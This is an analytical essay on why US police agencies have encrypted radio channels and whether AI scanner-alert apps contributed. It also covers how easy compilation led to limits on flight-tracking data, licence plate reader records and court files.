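But the policy doesn't require agencies to encrypt dispatch. Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which administers the policy in that state, tells agencies in its guide *Radio Traffic Encryption* that they need not encrypt their main channel and that the rule does not cover data from their own systems. The rule therefore doesn't apply to an address and a description of a disturbance from a 911 caller. The bureau also promises not to penalise agencies that have a plan for complying or that can't comply during a critical incident.

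Most police radio traffic may be of this unrestricted kind. Krauss reported in *Annunciation shooting leads Minneapolis to temporarily make police radio traffic public again* that Bob Fletcher, the sheriff of Ramsey County, Minnesota, put the share at about 98 percent. Fletcher opposes encryption and his figure is an estimate, but even if the restricted share were ten times as large as he estimated, about 80 percent of the traffic would be unrestricted.

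CISA's 2023 survey gives another reason to doubt that the FBI policy explains most encryption. According to Minnesota's guide, only the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) meets the policy's requirement. About 64 percent of local organisations with radios used some encryption, but only 29 percent used AES. More than half of those that encrypted therefore used methods that would not meet the requirement. Some were fire departments that rarely handle CJI, and some may have bought their equipment before they understood the requirement. Still, many organisations evidently encrypted for other reasons, or did so without complying.

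Agencies nevertheless present the policy as a mandate to close whole channels. Sedgwick County (2026) called encryption "necessary to meet this federal requirement" when it announced that Wichita's police, the sheriff and other local agencies in that part of Kansas would encrypt their channels. The requirement applies to sending CJI by radio, but not to sending a patrol car to a burglary.

A better argument for encrypting everything is that it saves officers from having to sort information as they speak. Under a split arrangement, an officer at a tense traffic stop must change channels or pick up a phone before hearing about a warrant, and one mistake broadcasts restricted data. An agency could reasonably decide that full encryption is safer and simpler, but it should then defend that choice on grounds of convenience and risk.

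### California's two options

On 12 October 2020, the California Department of Justice sent every agency that used its law enforcement data network a notice titled *Confidentiality of Information from the California Law Enforcement Telecommunications System (CLETS)*. The notice covered criminal justice information (CJI) and personally identifiable information, which it described as a person's name combined with details such as a driver's licence or Social Security number.

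Agencies could comply in either of two ways:

- encrypt their radio traffic, which would let them broadcast all of this information securely;
- adopt a policy that kept restricted database information, and those combinations of name and number, off open channels.

According to the notice, the second option would protect the information while "allowing for radio traffic with the information necessary to provide public safety." Agencies not yet complying had until 31 December to submit a plan and a timeline, but the notice set no date for finishing the work.

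Some agencies responded within weeks by restricting what officers could say or where they could say it. On 2 December, the San Diego Police Department told officers in an order, *Personal Identifying Information Over Encrypted Radio Frequencies* (2020), that they had to send such information over encrypted channels. Six days later, the City of Woodland's *Unencrypted Radio Communications* (2020) listed combinations of details that would reveal personal information if broadcast openly.

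Other police departments had turned to encryption by January 2022, including those in Palo Alto, Mountain View and San Francisco, according to American Police Beat's *Some California police departments are encrypting radio transmissions to protect personal information* (2022).

Fremont Police Department describes how policies that keep restricted information off the radio could give way to encryption. After the notice, many agencies moved sensitive exchanges to backup channels or in-car computers. Fremont treats these as interim measures and argues that the alternatives to encryption cost too much to continue, could endanger officers, or don't fully meet the standards. It quotes the notice's statement that "the transmission of such information must be encrypted." But that sentence is about restricted information, so it doesn't require an agency that keeps such information off the radio to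 encrypt its radio traffic. Fremont's page lists a restrictive policy as one of the two ways to comply.

In January 2020, before California acted, North Dakota told its agencies to encrypt all CJI sent by radio. Michigan's state police issued similar guidance in May 2025, Michigan News Source reported. As these sources describe them, both instructions cover only CJI, but each gave local agencies a new reason to reconsider open channels.

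### Does open radio endanger officers?

Police argue that suspects who listen to their radio can escape or prepare an ambush, and that bystanders who listen can reach a dangerous scene before officers do. The evidence for these claims came under scrutiny during the debate in Minneapolis, where police planned to encrypt all their radio traffic from 1 May 2025.

City officials provided no evidence that someone listening in had ever foiled an operation, according to Axios' *Minneapolis police to encrypt radio calls*, but they pointed to two other incidents. In July 2023, a man following the search for a murder suspect on a scanner got to the scene first and began livestreaming before officers could make an arrest, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis police to encrypt 911 radio traffic*. On another occasion, recordings of scanner audio fed a false rumour that someone had abducted a college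 student.

The manhunt is the stronger example because a livestream could have shown the suspect where officers were, and the man filming could have been hurt. The rumour is a reason to worry about misinformation, but it has little to do with officer safety. Local news outlets, however, argued in a letter to elected officials that scanner access sometimes helps reporters stop false rumours from spreading.

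Police replied that an open channel leaves them no protection if someone does misuse it. "There's no safeguard when it comes to radio communications," Sergeant Garrett Parten, a police spokesman, said in MPR News' *Police scanners in Minneapolis fall silent as MPD encrypts radio traffic* (2025). He also acknowledged that the public needs to know what its government is doing. The city launched an online list of recent 911 calls with a half-hour delay.

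Parten's argument is somewhat persuasive, because agencies would struggle to detect the harm they fear. If a burglar hears a patrol car dispatched and leaves early, police are unlikely to learn why he left. There are also older cases, such as the Long Beach ransom pickup in 1976. But police have used open channels for about a century. If listeners regularly put officers in danger, departments should be able to name more cases than these.

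Fletcher could not recall a case in which open radio had endangered officers, according to MN CRIME's *OUR VIEW*, an open letter against encryption. When the Hennepin County sheriff's office encrypted its radio some years earlier, critics complained that officials had given few examples of why it was needed. Public Record Media quoted Don Gemberling, a longtime advocate of public access to data, as asking, "Where is the evidence?"

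The safety argument is most convincing for tactical channels, and many agencies had encrypted those while leaving dispatch open. It is weaker for dispatch but still applies, because a routine call can turn into a manhunt within seconds, before anyone can move the conversation to a protected channel. Agencies have to weigh that risk against the danger that encryption will stop responders from hearing one another.

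### Victims, witnesses and people with phones

Privacy is a stronger reason to encrypt dispatch. The communications director for Salt Lake City's police told KSL that protecting sensitive personal information was the department's first priority. In St. Paul, Assistant Chief Paul Ford said encryption would also protect victims and witnesses whose details are broadcast and become linked to an incident. Joni Hodne, who directs Minneapolis's 911 centre, told Axios that the centre's channels had for years carried material that "really shouldn't be available unredacted to the public."

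The FBI policy does little to protect these people. When a woman calls 911 about a violent husband, the dispatcher gets her name and address from her, not from an FBI database. California's notice probably doesn't cover her address or the reason for her call either, since its examples of protected information are mostly names paired with identity numbers. To protect her, an agency has to go further than either rule requires. It could encrypt dispatch, or train dispatchers to leave names off the radio and send apartment numbers to the car's computer.

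Dispatchers had broadcast such details for decades, but phone apps let more people hear them. Washington's police chief was already citing remote listeners in 2011. Axios reports that many departments, in Minnesota and elsewhere, encrypted because apps had made listening so easy. Fremont's police also complained that people with scanners or phone apps could write down details or show up and disrupt an incident. Both complaints are about people listening to live audio and would apply even without transcription software.

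By spring 2025, New York, San Francisco, Denver, Baltimore and Chicago had all moved to encryption, though Chicago kept a delayed public stream. In the Minneapolis area, the suburbs of Edina and St. Louis Park and the sheriffs of four counties had also moved to encryption.

Some agencies that encrypted later had also planned to do so earlier. Sedgwick County switched to encrypted radio on 28 April 2026, when AI alert apps were already causing false alarms, but its emergency communications director said that the agencies had been preparing for two years, which puts the start of planning around the spring of 2024. The date of an agency's switch is therefore poor evidence of its reasons, which are better judged from what its officials wrote and said when they made the decision.

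## Have agencies closed their radio channels because of AI?

No American agency appears to have publicly named AI as a reason for encrypting its radio. In 2026, however, several agencies closed channels for reasons that AI alert apps make more pressing, and volunteers who stream police radio said other agencies were reconsidering open channels because of the apps. It is plausible that the apps have led agencies to close channels, but nobody has yet shown that they have.

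Evidence about an agency's motives comes in four grades, roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. The agency names AI when it explains its decision.
2. The agency gives a reason that AI apps would aggravate, such as strangers republishing victims' details, but doesn't mention AI.
3. The agency encrypts soon after a false AI alert or the launch of an AI product.
4. Someone outside the agency reports that its officials are considering encryption because of AI.

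Officials may have named AI as a reason in emails or council minutes that few people have read, and some decisions may leave no such record. In Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati, police chiefs were discussing in spring 2026 whether to encrypt routine dispatch, which each agency could do without a legislative vote. The president of the county's police association declined to give details, according to Hoodline's *Cincy Cops Eye Going Dark as Scanner Feeds Face Countywide Blackout* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Cincinnati Enquirer report. Supporters argued that criminals use live broadcasts to avoid arrest or target officers. The summary mentions CrimeRadar only as a service that would lose its source.

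### Grand County's explanation

On 20 May 2026, Grand County, Colorado, gave two days' notice that it would encrypt all its public safety radio. Earlier that month, anyone could hear the county's sheriff, local police, ambulances, search and rescue teams and fire departments on one Broadcastify stream, *Grand County Public Safety*.

The sheriff's office said it wanted to make responders safer, protect sensitive information and reduce the risk of people misusing radio traffic, misinterpreting it or sharing it without context, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Grand County public safety radio communication transfers to encryption*, which summarises a local news report. The sensitive information included names, addresses, medical information and officers' locations, the office said.

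Agencies have cited most of these concerns for years. Misinterpretation is unusual because the harm comes from AI alert apps getting radio traffic wrong, rather than from someone such as a burglar understanding it correctly. By May 2026, false alerts had caused confusion elsewhere in Colorado, including one that reported a training exercise in Frederick as a real fire.

AI also handles streams like Grand County's badly. iceman977th, who provides a similar feed in Kentucky, explained that such a stream can play police, fire and ambulance recordings back to back, which makes software more likely to confuse separate incidents. Broadcastify's founder, Lindsay Blanton, confirmed in the same discussion that CrimeRadar and NewsBreak had licences to use the platform's content. The apps could therefore have been processing Grand County's traffic, although there is no report of a false alert there.

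But people misinterpret radio traffic too. Officials in Minneapolis were already complaining in 2025 about a false abduction rumour that began with scanner audio, and a Facebook post can omit context as easily as an app can. None of the published quotations from Grand County's release mentions AI. On that evidence, the county belongs in the second grade, because the problem it cited is one that AI would worsen. A mention of AI elsewhere in the release would move it into the first.

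A Colorado county that encrypts its police radio in 2026 may be following an established practice rather than reacting to AI. Aurora encrypted its channels in 2016 and Denver followed in 2019, according to Yellow Scene, a local magazine that describes encryption as the norm across the state.

### Tucson and the trouble with timing

Tucson's police encrypted all their channels on 13 April 2026, three days after announcing the change. The Tucson Police Department's *Encryption FAQ* begins by citing scanner apps and online streams, which let anyone listen to sensitive conversations as they happen. Anthony Shelton, who supervises data analysts at the department, told the Arizona Daily Star that some listeners were piecing together victims' names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers and posting them on public websites. He called protecting victims the biggest reason for the change.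 A secondary reason was that suspects had used scanners to follow police activity.

Shelton described aggregation, which AI makes much easier. Software that transcribes every call could also collect every detail that officers broadcast about a victim. In Tucson, though, people seem to have aggregated information without AI. One Facebook group devoted to the city's police radio had more than 100,000 members.

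John Calvo, an engineer at Raytheon, launched a website called CitizenWatch in early April, only days before the police announcement. He had used the AI model Claude to help him write it, and it combined live scanner feeds with court appearances, traffic incidents and other local data. Judging by the dates alone, someone might conclude that the website provoked the closure.

The department's history makes that unlikely. It had replaced its radios about two years earlier because the manufacturer no longer supported the old ones, and the new radios included encryption at no extra cost. Damian Enderle had been hearing rumours of full encryption since he started a local crime-news page in early 2023. Calvo himself called the change inevitable.

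Dates are just as misleading in Sedgwick County, Kansas. The county made its switch 18 days after CrimeRadar falsely reported a school shooting in neighbouring Missouri, but it had long planned to do so. AI apps now cover every state, so almost any closure will come after some AI incident.

The same pressures can also lead to different decisions among Tucson's neighbours. The Pima County Sheriff's Department, which polices the surrounding area, has radios capable of encryption but told the Star that only a few of them use it.

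### People were already republishing police radio

Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, came closer to describing what AI companies do. In March 2026, two police majors presented a plan to encrypt the county's eight main dispatch channels (Hooke and Ferreira, 2026, *Police Radio Encryption*). They argued that listening once took special equipment and knowledge, and that the public rarely recorded what it heard. Now, they said, anyone with a smartphone can hear live and past traffic, outside parties store the recordings, and social media accounts "harvest broadcasts for content."

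This is an argument about practical obscurity. Listeners could always hear a victim's address, but it used to be gone once the dispatcher stopped speaking. Every part of the argument applies to AI alert apps, which collect recordings in bulk and republish them as text. But the majors' slides don't mention AI. The majors also gave other reasons, noting that officers had found scanner apps on the phones of people they arrested and that nine other police agencies in the region had already encrypted everything.

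By April 2025, officials in Owensboro, Kentucky, were saying that teenagers involved in gun crime wanted to appear on a social media page that reported scanner traffic. One official said in the Owensboro Times' *Law enforcement encrypting radio transmissions to increase safety and protect privacy* that some were taking part in shootings for that purpose. He also complained about people turning up at scenes for entertainment. A person with a scanner and a social media account can cause both problems without AI.

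Other agencies based their decisions mainly on concerns about live listening, which AI changes less. Shaw Local (2025) reported that when Grundy County, Illinois, announced encryption in November 2025, officials cited people who use open radio to evade police or interfere with emergency responses. The police chief of Boulder, Colorado, similarly wrote that criminals use scanner apps to track officers. A suspect can already track police by listening to a stream. An AI alert might save some effort, but it would usually arrive later than the stream and might be wrong.

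AI caused a closure only if the agency would otherwise have kept its channels open, or kept them open longer. Tucson and Fairfax had enough other reasons to encrypt. Even if their officials had AI apps in mind, the apps may not have changed the outcome.

### What the feed providers heard

The most direct claims that AI is driving encryption come from volunteers who supply the audio. One of them, iceman977th, wrote in December 2025 that five agencies in his part of eastern Kentucky had opposed encryption but were now discussing it with agencies that already used it. He blamed CrimeRadar's false alerts and said he had learned of the discussions from "a couple officials." The local coroner had just posted about a false report of a homicide.

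If he was right, agencies that had decided to stay open were changing their minds because of false alerts, which would be an effect of AI. But he didn't name the agencies, and he described only discussions, which may not have led to a decision.

The report from Wright County, Minnesota, is more specific but weaker evidence. In a separate thread he started, KD0FEO wrote that a fire department there had publicly corrected false CrimeRadar alerts. He described two of the county's fire tactical channels and its main fire dispatch channel as "in limbo." Technicians had been testing them that morning, and the county had encrypted its jail's radio a few months before. He feared that encryption would be next, but he didn't report that any official had told him so, and technicians test radio channels for many reasons.

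Both men objected to the apps, and the threat of encryption was one of their best arguments for persuading Broadcastify to restrict AI companies' access. Another provider, xicarusx, claimed that the false alerts had already directly caused a wave of encryption, but gave no examples. The providers may be right, since people who run feeds often know local dispatchers and officers, but someone should check whether those channels in Kentucky and Minnesota are still open.

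### Agencies that stayed open

Several agencies that had trouble with AI alerts responded by warning the public. After CrimeRadar falsely reported that an officer had been shot in Bend, Oregon, a police spokeswoman complained that there was "no accountability." Tangermann, who described her warning, does not mention any plan to encrypt police radio.

Three police chiefs in western Massachusetts also complained about these apps, but the Athol Daily News's lengthy coverage of their complaints did not mention encryption. After the false report of a shooter at the town hall in Orange, the town's chief, James Sullivan, investigated a second CrimeRadar report in May 2026, about a possible shooting involving a man and a woman. He found nothing in his department's records to match it, though people had already shared it on Facebook. The chief in neighbouring Athol called the technology troubling.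 Greenfield's chief worried about accuracy but hoped the apps would become useful.

These cases suggest that false alerts do not quickly lead agencies to encrypt, but they are weaker evidence about slower effects. Sedgwick County's agencies needed two years to prepare, so an agency that began planning after the false alerts of December 2025 might not encrypt until the end of 2027. Small towns may also have to wait until they can afford new radios.

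Seattle is a better counterexample because a new regional radio system allowed its police to extend encryption in 2026, and they chose to do so only for tactical channels and for sharing sensitive personal information. The Seattle Police Department said it would keep open its main dispatch channels, which supply AI apps with most of their ordinary calls.

### Closures that rest on older rules

Many recent closures are based on rules that predate AI alert apps. Police in Hayward, California, cited the state's 2020 notice on personal information when they prepared to encrypt their radio in autumn 2025, along with the other 14 law enforcement agencies in Alameda County (Hayward Police Department's *Community update regarding our radio communications system*). In St. Paul, Minnesota, an assistant chief said the department had to encrypt to comply with federal rules. Agencies in that area had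 been closing channels since 2019, and Anoka County plans to do so in 2028, according to the Star Tribune's *More Twin Cities law enforcement locking down police radio traffic, stirring debate*.

In Michigan, the pressure comes from a 2023 FBI audit, which found that agencies were not following the bureau's rules for protecting data sent by radio. The state police gave them time to buy equipment but warned that they could face penalties after 1 October 2026, Michigan News Source reported.

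Officials were citing those rules to explain encryption before the apps spread. In 2024 the sheriff of Douglas County, Kansas, called encryption an unfunded federal mandate and said, "This was not our choice at the local level" (Douglas County Sheriff's Office (2024)). AI therefore isn't needed to explain why other agencies said much the same a year or two later. But since the rules don't require agencies to encrypt dispatch, officials who cite them may have other motives too, and AI could be one.

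### Why fire channels are a useful test

The usual police reasons for encryption apply less to fire and ambulance channels. Suspects have little reason to track fire crews, and crews rarely broadcast anyone's criminal history. Fire departments also have a strong reason to leave their channels unencrypted, because they often work with neighbouring crews who may not have the encryption key.

Agencies that encrypt police radio have therefore often left fire and ambulance channels unencrypted. Spalding (2023) reported in *Local Police Chatter No Longer Available On Scanners* that scanners in Kosciusko County, Indiana, could still receive fire and ambulance calls after the sheriff and the Warsaw police encrypted most of their traffic in 2023. Grant County, Washington, divided its channels the same way. An official at its dispatch centre said the main purpose of the encryption was to protect law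 enforcement personnel, according to 610 KONA's *Grant County law enforcement dispatch goes silent to the public*.

AI alerts give fire departments their own reason to encrypt. Firefighters practise emergencies over the radio, and the false alerts in both Frederick and Wright County came from training exercises. If AI is causing closures, fire channels should be closing more often than they did before 2025.

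Grand County fits that prediction, since it closed its fire and ambulance channels along with the rest. But Ellis County, Kansas, did the same in July 2024, before AI alert apps spread. Janney (2024) reported that ten agencies there, five of them fire or ambulance services, encrypted at once as part of a radio upgrade and a statewide effort to protect information sent over the air. A county that encrypts all its channels at once may include the fire channels only because it has reasons to encrypt the police ones.

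Ambulance channels are also a less reliable test of AI's effect than fire channels. Crews broadcast patients' addresses and medical conditions, so privacy was a good reason to encrypt these channels long before AI. Grand County listed medical information among its concerns.

The clearest evidence that AI led to a closure would be a county that encrypted its police channels years ago, deliberately left fire dispatch open, and then closed it after a series of false AI alerts. The reasons for encrypting police radio couldn't explain the later change, because they already existed when the county left fire dispatch open. Wright County's fire channels are worth watching, whatever the county does with its police radio, because feed providers have already linked them to false alerts.

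### What comparison would show an effect

Comparing the number of closures before and after 2025 would not show whether AI caused them. Agencies replace radios as they wear out, and Michigan's deadline falls in the same year that AI alerts became common, so a rise in encryption there could have nothing to do with AI.

A better method would be to compare counties where volunteers upload local radio to Broadcastify with similar counties where nobody does. AI companies can easily get audio from the first group but would have to find another source for the second. If the apps cause closures, closures should increase more in the first group than in the second after the apps arrive.

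Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of open fire channels closing each year rose from 2 percent before the apps to 7 percent afterwards in counties with uploads, and from 1 percent to 3 percent in counties without them. The two-point rise in counties without uploads reflects new radios, state rules and other changes that affected all counties. Subtracting it from the five-point rise in counties with uploads leaves three percentage points as an estimate of the apps' effect.

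The calculation accounts for counties with uploads always having had more human listeners, because that difference predates the apps. The result would still be misleading if something else changed in only one group. For example, large counties might be more likely to have volunteers and also be replacing their radios sooner. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing counties within the same state that have radio systems of similar age.

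Whether software mishears a harmless phrase as a shooting is partly luck, so researchers could also use false alerts as a comparison. Among towns with similar amounts of radio traffic and similar equipment, they could check whether those that had a serious false alert were more likely to encrypt over the next two or three years. They would have to exclude towns that had decided to encrypt before the alert.

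RadioReference's *State of Colorado DTRS*, a hobbyist database of the state's shared radio system, contains some of the necessary data because it records updates to talkgroups' encryption settings. For example, it lists an update for one Lincoln County talkgroup on 27 May 2026. These dates show when someone edited the database, which may be weeks after the agency changed the channel.

Researchers would also have to distinguish encryption from other reasons a channel goes silent. According to Boulder County (2026), its sheriff's office began a month-long trial in May 2026 that moved dispatch traffic from older VHF channels to the statewide digital network. People with traditional scanners would have heard nothing on the old channels, whether or not the new ones were encrypted.

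## Does cheap compilation lead to restrictions on other public data?

Easy compilation has led to restrictions on several other kinds of public data. Volunteers with inexpensive receivers made private jets trackable, and Congress then let owners hide their names. A judge in Washington State opened police licence plate images to anyone who asked, and the legislature closed them again within five months. Judges and lawmakers won protection for their home addresses after gunmen attacked some of them at home. AI usually played no part, and ordinary databases and scripts could do most of the compiling.

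### How private jets became trackable

Many aircraft carry ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) equipment, which works out the aircraft's position by satellite and transmits it every half second, along with altitude, speed, heading and an identification code. The signals are unencrypted, according to a guide from a network of investigative journalists (GIJN, 2019, since updated). A receiver costing as little as $20 can pick them up from about 200 miles away if nothing blocks the line of sight. Amateurs run most of the tens of thousands of receivers and pass the data to tracking websites, much as feed providers supply Broadcastify with police radio. In return, the websites give these amateurs free access to their most expensive subscriptions.

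Plane spotters traditionally had to see an aircraft near an airport to identify it. Software-defined radio, in which a computer does much of a receiver's work, let anyone track aircraft quickly and at scale, according to *Classi-Fly* (2019), a paper on inferring aircraft types from open data.

The signal doesn't contain the owner's name, but its code belongs to one aircraft, and pilots can't easily or legally change it. A tracker can match the code to a registration number and look up the owner in the US aircraft registry. Combining these records produces a history of where someone's jet has been. It is a less reliable history of where the owner has been, because the owner may have rented the jet out or sent it away for maintenance.

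Jack Sweeney, a student in Florida, ran a Twitter account that posted the movements of Elon Musk's main jet. After Musk bought Twitter, the company shut the account down and banned posts of real-time locations. Sweeney then started an account that posted the jet's movements with a one-day delay.

Sweeney's bots were automatic, but he wrote in *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* that he used no AI in any of his processes and that he and other enthusiasts identified aircraft manually.

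Journalists have applied machine learning to the same data. In 2016 Peter Aldhous of BuzzFeed News reported that FBI and Department of Homeland Security planes routinely circled over most major American cities. He later trained an algorithm on those planes' flights and used it to find more such planes, according to GIJN. Open flight data can therefore expose government surveillance as well as private travel.

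### Owners can hide, but their aircraft can't

Since 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft owners ask for some protection from tracking. Under its current blocking programme, it gives companies flight data only if they agree not to show any aircraft on the programme's list. The agreement doesn't bind a site such as ADS-B Exchange, which gets its data from volunteers' antennas.

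A second programme, begun in 2019, lets owners use a temporary identification code that isn't linked to their registration number. It works only in American airspace, and owners can change the code at most once every 20 days. Sweeney points out that if an aircraft parks under one code and starts up under another in the same place, trackers can guess that it is the same aircraft. They also look for familiar routes and photographs of the tail number.

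In 2024 Congress let private aircraft owners ask the FAA to withhold their personal details in the registry from the public. Section 803 of that year's FAA law, quoted in TWZ's *Congress Has Made Fully Obscuring Aircraft Ownership Information A Reality*, bars "broad dissemination or display" of the details after such a request. Government agencies can still get the information. FAA's *Request for Comment to Withhold Certain Aircraft Registration Information from Public Dissemination* (2025) listed the details as names, postal and email addresses, and telephone numbers. The agency also asked what would happen if it withheld them automatically for all private owners. Its websites were receiving more than a million visits a month for aircraft reports and searches.

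In late August 2026, aircraft owners still had to apply individually to have their ownership data withheld, according to the FAA's *Request to Withhold Aircraft Ownership Data*. They had to upload a signed request, and the option wasn't open to government aircraft or to aircraft that offered flights to the public for hire.

Aviation groups want the FAA to go further. Ryan (2026), in *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data*, reported that four of them had asked the agency to disclose owners' details only when the registry's own purposes require it. In their letter, AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), they complain of "increasingly sophisticated methods" for aggregating registry information with other databases, but don't mention AI. Their best argument is that the law requires owners to supply their addresses for registration. However,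 airports have reasons to want to know who owns an aircraft. AAAE (2025), which represents airport executives, urged the FAA to maintain safety, compliance and operators' accountability as it made the changes.

Sweeney doubts that hiding names in the registry will stop trackers like him. He writes that trackers usually learn which jet belongs to a celebrity from news reports and similar sources, and rarely search the whole registry. The change may do more for ordinary pilots, whose home addresses a stranger could otherwise look up using the number on a parked plane.

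None of these measures restricts who can receive the ADS-B signal itself. Encrypting it would mean upgrading aircraft and ground stations and getting other countries to agree, because ADS-B is an international standard. An early draft of the 2024 law would have ordered a study of encryption, but lawmakers removed that provision.

The signal should also stay open for safety, because pilots need to know about nearby aircraft, whoever owns them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. On 17 November 2026 congressional leaders agreed in principle to require aircraft that broadcast ADS-B signals to carry receivers for them too, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026).

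### Limiting what people do with the signals

The House of Representatives has proposed leaving the signals open but restricting some uses of them. In April 2026 it voted 396–10 for the ALERT Act, an aviation safety bill written after the collision. Section 105 would stop public bodies and companies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from aircraft owners without their consent. Airports could still charge landing fees, but they would have to identify the aircraft some other way. The section would also generally prevent officials from opening a civil investigation based only on ADS-B data.

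*Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The FAA's administrator told senators that ADS-B was meant for safety and awareness of nearby aircraft, not for collecting fees or taxes. Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a campaign group, called the provision "a tax break for the jet-set". The Congressional Budget Office expected the lost revenue to be small. In a poll that the group paid for, 36 percent of likely voters supported the provision at first and 25 percent opposed it. After they heard arguments from both sides, support fell to 28 percent and opposition rose to 49 percent.

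Florida, Louisiana and Montana already restrict billing based on ADS-B for at least some aircraft. The federal provision is undecided. The Senate's bill has no equivalent, and Walsh's account of the November deal doesn't mention the restriction. Senator Jerry Moran said he wouldn't be shocked if the debate lasted into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*).

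### Washington opened its plate images and then closed them

Police compile the data from licence plate readers, and the public gets access later, if at all. A camera photographs passing cars, and software turns each plate into text that officers can search by time and place. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records That Can Be Requested* describes the cameras made by Flock Safety, a major supplier, as AI scanners. AI therefore helps create this database, whereas AI alert apps process radio traffic that already exists.

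Jose Rodriguez, a tattoo artist in Walla Walla, asked several Washington agencies for their images and data. Two cities, Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley, asked a court to declare theirs exempt from the state's Public Records Act. On 6 November 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled that the images were public records and that no exemption applied. She added that a record can be public even if the agency doesn't possess it, so, as EFF emphasised, a city can't avoid disclosure by having a company store its data.

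In InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers*, Spokane sheriff John Nowels explained that a violent man looking for a former partner could request every sighting of her car in the past month. The man would need only her plate number and a rough idea of where she lived.

In Snohomish County, opponents of disclosure argued that an unhappy litigant could track a judge's car in the same way. Judge Wilson asked why the city should be able to "invade everybody's privacy" while nobody else could see the results, and ruled that the footage was public, according to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record*. A judge in Pierce County had reached the opposite conclusion in December.

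Disclosure would have shown residents how much the police were recording, but it would also have let a stalker search the records as a detective could.

Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley switched off their license plate readers before the Skagit ruling, and Redmond, Lynnwood and Skamania County did so afterwards, according to GeekWire's *Washington state cities turn off license plate reader cameras*. Other communities delayed new systems, according to The Herald's *Judge denies request to exempt Flock footage from Public Records Act* (2025).

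Skamania's sheriff gave the clearest explanation when his office disabled all six of its cameras within a week and said the ruling endangered public safety by opening the data to anyone, according to American Immigration Council and IRIS. Elsewhere the ruling was only one reason. Gaitán reports in *WA cities reconsider Flock traffic cameras* that officials and residents also worried about federal immigration agencies getting the data.

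Cities wanted the law changed too. They were receiving many requests for plate data, which cost money to answer and raised security concerns, according to *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026) by AWC, an association of Washington's cities. AWC helped develop a bill, which the governor signed on 30 March 2026. At least 23 other states already had rules for plate readers, according to Government Technology's *Washington State Is Poised to Rein in License Plate Readers* (2026).

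Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) restricts both the public and the police:

- Plate data is exempt from public records requests, except for genuine research that doesn't identify anyone.
- Agencies must delete most data after 21 days.
- They may not use the cameras for immigration enforcement or collect data around schools, courts, places of worship, food banks and certain clinics.
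- They must publish yearly figures, including how many plates they read and how many matches led to stops or arrests, along with the cameras' locations.

The deletion rule alone would not have solved the problem Nowels described, because three weeks of sightings could still show where a woman lives. The exemption solves it, but also prevents drivers from using a records request to see what the police hold about their own cars.

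Stanwood planned to turn its 14 cameras back on after the law passed, according to a news summary in Stop Flock's *Articles & Evidence*, a page run by opponents of the cameras. The city had turned the cameras off while the images might be public, and the law made the images exempt, so the city seems to have been reacting to public access. But the law also dealt with the fear of immigration enforcement, so Stanwood's decision can't show which change mattered more.

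The exemption came too late for the two cities in the original case. A judge ruled that it didn't cancel requests people had made before it took effect, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*.

### The dispute over police search logs

Plate readers also produce records about the police. Each time an officer searches the system, it logs who searched, when, for what and why. Washington's law requires agencies to keep these logs for two years, and the new exemption doesn't cover them, as AWC (2026) pointed out.

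Logs have exposed misuse. According to the Institute for Justice's (2026) list of cases, officials in Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered their cameras after a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data. The list also includes a South Carolina sheriff's lieutenant who lost his job after allegedly running 62 unauthorised searches for his wife and other people he knew.

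But logs can also identify the people police are looking for. A website called Have I Been Flocked? combined logs that agencies had released under public records laws. Some departments had forgotten to remove the plate numbers. The site's database covered about 184 million searches and 4.4 million plates, according to Gadget Review's *Police License Plate Searches Leak Into Public Search Results*. Because agencies share data through Flock's network, one department's log could include searches by thousands of others. One careless release could therefore reveal investigations across the country.

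404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that Flock responded by threatening the website Have I Been Flocked? and limiting what people can get through records requests. The website's posts add details, though it is a party to the dispute. Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* describes an email in which a Flock executive suggested that agencies temporarily turn off national sharing while the company worked on redaction. According to the website's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, the company and police departments also replaced the codes that distinguished individual officers with the word "redacted".

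Removing plate numbers protects suspects, victims and investigations much more than removing officers' codes does, and removing the codes makes a pattern like the lieutenant's 62 searches very hard for outsiders to spot. Washington's law seems to reflect this difference. It requires agencies to record each user's identity, and it calls for partial redaction of unique identifiers, such as plate numbers, that officers typed into a search. It doesn't specify how much of a plate an agency must hide.

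Combining these logs didn't require AI. They are already tables, and an ordinary database program can join tables and search them by plate.

### Home addresses and court files

Courts faced the problem of easy compilation long before language models existed. Anyone could read a paper court file, but only by going to the courthouse. After federal courts put their files online, they adopted redaction rules that took effect in December 2007. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 requires filers to shorten Social Security and financial account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year and children's names to initials. The matching criminal rule, 49.1, also requires them to shorten home addresses to the city and state, but the civil rule doesn't cover home addresses. Filers are responsible for the redactions, and court clerks don't have to check them.

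In Social Security benefit cases and many immigration cases, the civil rule lets anyone read the full electronic file at the courthouse, but people outside the case can see only the list of filings and the court's decisions online. The file remains technically public, but the need to visit the courthouse preserves some practical obscurity for people whose medical or family history is in it.

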